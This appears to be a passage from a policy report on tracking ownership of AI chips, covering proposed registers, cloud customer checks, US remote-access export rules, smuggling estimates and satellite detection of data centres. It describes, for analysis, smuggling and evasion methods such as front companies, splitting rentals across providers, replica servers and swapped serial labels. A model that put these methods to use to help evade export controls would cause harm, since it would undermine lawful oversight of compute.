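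Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global system with two registers. In the first, chipmakers would report how many chips they make, the chips' specifications and who buys them. The second would track each finished chip through every transfer. An international body would keep the records but might have no power to punish anyone. Instead, it would alert national governments, which could seize unregistered chips at customs or cut a company off from firmware updates and new equipment.

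| Proposal | Who keeps the register | What it records | Smallest holding covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | International consortium | Each chip's number and owner | Individuals' purchases may be exempt | Not estimated |
| CNAS, 2023 | BIS | Owners of exported chips; resales, losses and destruction | Might exempt purchases of 8 or fewer | About $11 million a year |
| CNAS, 2025 | BIS | Foreign transfers and moves | More than 100 items | Not estimated |
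| Al Ramiah and colleagues | New international body | Production, sales, ownership history, location and declared use | Every chip above a performance threshold | Not estimated |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 amendment | US Commerce Department, if it chooses | Location and current user of exported chips | No minimum for the optional record | Not estimated |

Exemptions for small holdings save a lot of paperwork, but buyers can exploit them. A hundred front companies buying eight H100s each would together have the 800 needed for a year-long run at the EU's threshold. The 100-item limit allows more chips than it appears to, because its export category covers whole computers as well as parts. If each item is a server with eight chips, a company could move 800 chips without notifying anyone. BIS could reduce the risk by adding up related purchases, but it would first have to know that the buyers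 were related.

The three American schemes would also miss chips that never fall under American export rules. A treaty would need matching records from Chinese factories, including those that make Huawei's AI chips.

#### Whether a register exists today

No government is publicly known to keep a register that follows AI chips from owner to owner. In September 2026, CSET was still recommending that a single body take responsibility for each chip's intended location. The Chip Security Act would permit but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record.

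Chipmakers know which serial numbers they have issued and whom they sold the chips to, but that customer is often a server builder or distributor. Nvidia's optional inventory software could reveal more, but only about owners who install it. Ansari cites research that used customs records to find countries through which restricted chips may be passing, but the customs category covers integrated circuits in general and does not identify individual chips.

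Information about who owns which chip is scattered among makers, distributors, operators and governments. Combining it would take a law that makes all the companies report in the same format, and somebody to check the reports.

### Why legal title is not enough

An inspector with a perfect record of legal owners would often still not know which company uses the chips. Companies commonly hold expensive equipment through subsidiaries or lease it from a finance company. Lenders may also ask for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own certain assets and borrow against them. This makes it easier for the lender to claim the chips if the business using them fails.

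Suppose such a vehicle borrows from a bank and buys 5,000 chips. It leases them to a data-centre firm in Malaysia. The firm rents 3,000 of them by the hour to a software company in Singapore, whose parent company is in China. The directory lists as owner the vehicle, which may have no staff and may never have had physical possession of the chips.

| Rule or task | Who it must reach in this example |
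|---|---|
| Control on exporting chips | The vehicle that buys them, the Malaysian firm that receives them, and their parent companies |
| Random inspection | The Malaysian firm, which controls the building |
| Operating licence in the chip's firmware | The Malaysian firm, which has to load the licence |
| Limit on remote access | The Malaysian firm, which must find out who owns its customer |
| Limit on training | The Singapore company, which has the code, data and training transcript |
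| Reports of resale or repossession | The vehicle and its bank |

A useful directory would also need to record changes of control and repossessions, which would not count as chip sales. If investors sold the vehicle itself, its new owners would control all 5,000 chips while the directory still showed the same company. If the vehicle missed its loan payments, the bank might take the chips and move them.

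Smugglers also use these legal forms. CNAS's 2025 report describes two likely routes. In the first, a shell company with no real business buys small lots of chips from resellers and sends them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy many chips directly from manufacturers and pass on only some of them. The cloud company is harder to recognise because it has working machines and paying customers, so a visitor would have to check serial numbers to discover that some chips had gone.

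The directory should list at least the owner, the operator, the site and the parent company. Users may change every hour, so it makes more sense for the operator to record them and show the records to the regulator when necessary.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are, under "know your customer" rules against money laundering. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. In Ansari's summary, a provider would verify a customer's identity, beneficial owners, key staff and stated purpose. It would then add up the customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data.

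An H100 running at full speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. If that were the limit, a provider might set its first warning at half of this, or 14 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 H100s uses 240,000 chip-hours a day and would trigger the warning after about 58 days. The run would then be at most half finished, and less than a quarter finished at a realistic speed, so the provider would have time to ask questions.

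But the customer could rent 2,500 H100s from each of four providers, and each provider would see only a quarter of the run. If the chips ran at full speed, no provider would reach its first warning. If they ran at 40% of full speed, the warnings would come only when the run was about 80% finished. Linking machines at four companies would slow the training, though low-communication methods reduce the slowdown. Somebody would have to add up the customer's use across all four providers to detect the run early, and the customer might have rented under four company names.

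Beneficial ownership matters here. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, however many other companies are in between. Many countries make companies identify anyone who owns more than about 25%, so five partners with 20% each may go unidentified. Coverage also has gaps. In March 2025, for instance, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to it.

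Banking also shows the risk of relying on private companies to do the checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the $1.3 billion penalty that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 as evidence that governments can enforce such rules, but the case also shows that a large, regulated company can neglect them for years. A cloud provider that loses money by turning customers away has a similar incentive to neglect its checks.

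### American rules on remote access

For years, US controls on buying AI chips largely did not extend to renting them. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Officials tightened the rules several times in 2026. In January, a new rule required Chinese companies that received chips under certain licences to check their own customers and block unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that this will work well in China, where shell companies can hide who benefits and the boundary between civilian and military use is unclear.

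On 31 May, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the subsidiary receiving them is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. Exporters cannot be expected to record a buyer's nationality consistently when officials disagree about whether it depends on the subsidiary or its parent.

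A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

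"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is about 760 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% of full speed, they could perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year.

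BIS counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to divide one large cluster on paper. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies without taking any of them over the threshold. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. It requires data centres and exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by people in the restricted countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). They will have no common register of owners to consult.

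Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This threat is weaker against a company that already has enough chips than against one that wants to buy more. The remote-access licence in the annual defence bill would go further.

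The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can be exempt, but exporters have to report the shipments. Those reports could give Commerce a small part of a register, covering the buyers it trusts most. The details may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

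### Secrecy, surveillance and military chips

A complete directory would show how much computing power every company had and how quickly it was buying more. Competitors would value that information, and so would anyone planning to rob or sabotage a data centre. The organisation keeping the directory could publish only totals, but owners would still have to trust it with the full list.

Sealed entries could reduce the need for trust. An owner would write down a chip's number, model and location, add a long random number, and give the keeper only a hash of the whole entry. The random number would stop the keeper from working out the entry by trying every possible chip and location. If the Verifier drew that entry for inspection, the owner would reveal the original, the keeper would check that it produced the same hash, and an inspector would go to see the chip. The keeper could also compare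 the number of entries with the number of chips that factories had shipped.

An owner with 100,000 chips could cheat this simple version by hiding 4,000 of them and listing 4,000 others twice. The total would be right, and every entry would lead to a real chip. With 59 random inspections, the chance of opening both copies of a duplicated entry would be only about 1 in 700. The keeper could catch duplicates if it saw the serial numbers, while the owners' names and sites stayed sealed.

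Some customers worry less about a list of owners than about the monitoring it might lead to. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* objects to an earlier version of the Act, which raised the possibility of checking what chips were computing. It predicts that Chinese manufacturers will advertise their products as "tracking-free" if the Act passes. The June 2026 amendment dropped the idea of checking computations, and a list of owners would not reveal them. The objection applies more strongly to the register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, which would include each chip's declared purpose and rely on audits of how owners used it. A narrower register would give companies less reason to avoid American chips.

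Armed forces will want to keep their chips off any list. But exempting them entirely would let every government legally hold unlisted chips, and 10,000 H100s would be enough to train the trillion-weight model in a year. Shavit points out that Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random under the START treaties because it received the same assurance about American missiles. New START, signed in 2010, also gave each missile its own number. These treaties are a useful precedent for listing military equipment, although missiles are far fewer than chips and much harder to move unnoticed. As a compromise, governments might accept sealed entries for military chips, with inspectors examining the chips at a neutral site instead of on the base.

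Rival governments would also have to agree on who keeps the directory. CSET suggests a third party certified by BIS, which may satisfy American companies that do not want a competitor to hold their data, but China would hardly consider it neutral. A consortium that included both countries would be more acceptable, and each could keep its own copy of the sealed entries to prevent the other from changing them.

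The chips that already exist when the directory starts may cause the hardest argument. A government that reported every chip on its territory might have to admit that some of its companies had bought smuggled ones, and those companies would have good reason to stay silent. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would make an honest first count more likely, but the United States would then have to let Chinese companies keep chips they had obtained despite US export controls.

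## How much is known about who holds AI chips today

Without a register, outside analysts have to use chipmakers' reported revenue and large buyers' reported capital spending to estimate who bought what. This is enough to work out roughly how many chips exist and which companies own most of them.

### The owners in plain sight

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 among its largest owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

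| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of the world's AI computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips | just over 5% | just over 1 million |
| xAI | 3% | 0.6 million |
| Everyone else | about 21% | about 4 million |

A government that obtained the inventories of five companies could therefore list most of the world's AI computing power. The chips in the last row would be much harder to list. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns them, but the owners include CoreWeave and dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, and research laboratories. The row presumably also includes most of the chips that smugglers took to China, because Nvidia would have recorded selling them to somebody else. A hidden training run the size of Grok 4's would need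 about 40,000 H100s for a year, or 1% of this group's holdings.

Even the figures for the largest companies involve some guesswork. Nvidia rarely names its buyers, but it tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI splits that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. In 2024, analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but it adds roughly 90,000 chips to Meta's estimated total, because Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips that year.

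These estimates also differ from a directory in what they count as ownership. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that seems to control them, even if a joint venture or finance company has legal title. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so some chips may not yet have reached the company listed as their owner. The ownership figures do not cover location, for which Epoch AI uses customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

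The figures also go out of date quickly. If the stock reaches the projected 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, about three fifths of it will have been sold after the period covered by Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

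### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, but the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

The range is wide because the method multiplies two uncertain numbers. Journalists had found dozens of dealers selling banned chips in China. CNAS assumed there were about 38 to 150 dealers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million.

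Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a version of this method and adds another that starts outside China. Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

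| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Known diversions, scaled up | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Dealers and their sales in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%). A rate of 10% instead of 80% would make the estimated total eight times as large. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

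Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a similar total, 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Zakaria started from CNAS's estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling these chips is legal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as the two countries classifying the same goods differently. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade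 minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025).

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

### How chips disappeared from the records

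EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the alleged use of seemingly legitimate companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Most of the allegations in the American cases below have not been tested at trial, but if true, they show which entries in a directory of chip owners would have been wrong.

#### Silicon ordered for somebody else

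Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from manufacturing Huawei's designs. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had been making a matching die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to its trade blacklist in January 2025.

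Epoch AI reports that a later teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, found TSMC dies and memory from South Korean companies. Huawei appears to have obtained enough parts through intermediaries for roughly a million of these chips.

Counting wafers at the factory would not have exposed this, because TSMC could account for everything it made and the customer on the order was a real company. The paperwork did not show whom the dies were for. The chain of custody that Shavit proposes might have helped, because the customer would have had to report where it sent the dies for packaging and who bought the finished chips.

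#### A cloud company with too few chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. The roughly 50,000 missing chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to be newer and faster than the H100.

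This is the previous section's stock balance with real numbers, and more than a third of the expected chips are missing. They might be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and in Epoch AI's model it is possible that none of them went to China. Someone with a directory could have asked for each missing chip by serial number. Owners' names in the directory would have been less useful, because C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a network of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China.

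On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly worked on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). They accuse Shao of using several companies to hide that server orders were really for Megaspeed and customers in China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). One of those companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

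#### Replicas on the shelves

Prosecutors added Shao to a case they had brought in March 2026 against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. They say the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers took most of the servers to China. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that Super Micro is not a defendant and says it has cooperated with investigators.

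According to the indictment, the buyer did not have room for most of the servers it ordered. To satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas. CFO Dive reports that they also moved serial-number stickers between machines before an inspection by the US Commerce Department. The inspectors would have found about the expected number of apparent servers in the expected building, with matching serial numbers.

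This trick had been reported before. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, had told Congress about a December 2024 report in The Information that smugglers were copying serial numbers when they heard an inspection was coming (Allen, in *Written Testimony*). Labels can be copied, so a matching serial number doesn't prove that the original chip is present. Remote attestation would have exposed the replicas, because they contained no chips with the right keys.

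The new charges make Epoch AI's smuggling total harder to interpret. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents on its list. In April, Epoch AI thought Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case were different companies with different suppliers. If some of the servers that Shao allegedly ordered are also among those missing from Megaspeed, the list counts them twice.

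#### Trackers in the shipments

American officials have sometimes tracked shipments directly instead of relying on paperwork. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, including servers made by Dell and Super Micro. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. The officials used them only for shipments they already thought suspicious.

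A tracker can show where one shipment goes without any help from the buyer or the chipmaker, which makes it useful evidence in court. But smugglers know about trackers. According to court papers in a case from the same month, one suspect told another to check servers for one. Trackers also work only if investigators choose the right shipment, so they cannot substitute for the routine location checks that CSET and the Chip Security Act's supporters want for exported chips.

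Officials may also overlook buyers in their own country. In November 2026, CBS News found that American companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A register that recorded only the country where each buyer was based would have listed these companies as American.

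### Chips a Western register would miss

A register of AI chips would have to add every chip sold before it began, relying on whatever help their owners were willing to give. High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind the AI company DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first American controls on such chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-Flyer broke no export rule by buying them and would have no obligation to report them to an American agency now.

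An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, but 10,000 A100s running at 40% of full speed could still perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, four times the EU's threshold. Older chips matter less for the largest runs, though, because the total stock has grown so fast. Epoch AI starts its sales data in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and thinks chips sold in the last two years provide most of the world's computing power.

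Chips made in China would be missing too. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Huawei's output at 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to ship this year. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%.

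Outsiders might estimate Huawei's production from its supplies of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in most AI chips. Epoch AI sees this memory as the main limit on Huawei's output, and expects that Huawei would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. But Huawei has adapted, and half of its 2026 chips probably use slower, more widely available memory. An inspector who tracked only high-bandwidth memory would miss those chips, and even a perfect count of parts would not show who owns the finished chips.

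### The size of run that could stay hidden

An H100 running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Multiplying this by the number of unlisted chips gives the largest run they could complete in a year.

| Chips that a Western register might miss | H100-equivalents | Largest run in a year, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s | 3,200 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Chips apparently missing from Megaspeed | 111,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
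| Smuggled chips, low estimate | 290,000 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Smuggled chips, median estimate | 660,000 | 8.3 × 10^27 |
| Smuggled chips, high estimate | 1.6 million | 2 × 10^28 |
| Huawei's projected output in 2026 | 880,000 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

Even at the low estimate, the smuggled chips would be enough for a training run seven times the size of Grok 4's. Smuggling is hard to measure, but the uncertainty would matter here only if the true number were far below anything the evidence supports.

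How the chips are distributed matters much more. Dealers told the New York Times in 2024 that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. A buyer with 300 H100s could perform less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, well below the EU's threshold, while a buyer with 2,000 could exceed it. Most smuggled chips are probably spread across many companies and used for ordinary work. Combining them all into one training cluster would require moving them or linking distant sites, which would slow the training and create more evidence.

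Some holdings are larger. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents. The trillion-weight run in the earlier examples needs about 10,000.

The smallest training run that inspections could reliably catch depends on how many unlisted chips one developer could gather. With 50,000 H100-equivalents, a developer could perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year using unlisted chips alone. A Verifier could then promise to catch only runs larger than Grok 4's. It could lower the limit to about 10^26 FLOP by ruling out unlisted stocks of more than 8,000 H100-equivalents, and to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by ruling out stocks of more than 800. Current records do not support either claim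 for China, and it would be hard to use them to support the 800-chip claim anywhere.

The outlook is better for rules about the largest training runs. If these runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP in spring 2027. After that, a frontier run would need more than all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But the stock of smuggled chips is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

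### Finding data centres without a register

A large cluster needs a building, a power supply and cooling, which are hard to hide from above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia through seven high-resolution satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025, so an observer had about 20 months' warning. Coloured streaks over the cooling towers showed that fans were turning. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment, company statements and the types of chip available to estimate that by August 2026 the site was using 170 megawatts for computing and held about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

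An analyst can tell little from the power estimate about which chips are inside. The figure of 81,000 assumes the site uses Huawei's Ascend chips. If 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts, the same supply could run up to about 136,000 H100s. An analyst who was wrong about the type of chip would misjudge the site's computing power by a factor of 1.7. The images also would not show whether any of the chips had been smuggled.

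Smaller clusters are harder to find:

| Hidden run, over a year | H100s at 40% of full speed | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP (trillion-weight model) | 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 50 megawatts |

A 50-megawatt site would stand out unless it was part of a larger one, but a factory or office building could easily use a megawatt without attracting attention. A developer willing to accept slower training could also split a larger run among several such buildings.

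There appears to be no published measurement of how often analysts find data centres that someone is trying to hide. Kimpson and colleagues reported high detection rates, but only for buildings that somebody has already found and metered. Information is incomplete even for data centres that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's database of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Coverage of China is thinner. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI systems as a lower bound, and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because too little information is available.

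Purchase records can lead investigators to smaller sites, but they are incomplete. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in half a year, mostly as part of larger contracts. It thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

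Whistleblowers can report things that satellite images and invoices don't show, including who uses the chips. CNAS has recommended a programme to encourage them. Its value would depend on how many people knew about a hidden project. If, purely for illustration, each of them had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 insiders would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, while one with 20 would have an 18% chance. A government could also make reports less likely by choosing people it trusted and punishing anyone who talked.

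Together, these methods could make it risky to hide a frontier cluster, which is where a directory most needs outside help, but they could not replace the directory. Suppose a directory listed 81,000 H100-equivalents at a site like Horinger, and analysts using satellite images could be wrong by a third in either direction. The images would be consistent with anything from 54,000 to 108,000, so they would not reveal whether the owner kept 10,000 unlisted chips there or secretly sold 10,000 listed ones. An inspector inside the building could find out by checking serial numbers, but would need the directory's list to check them against.
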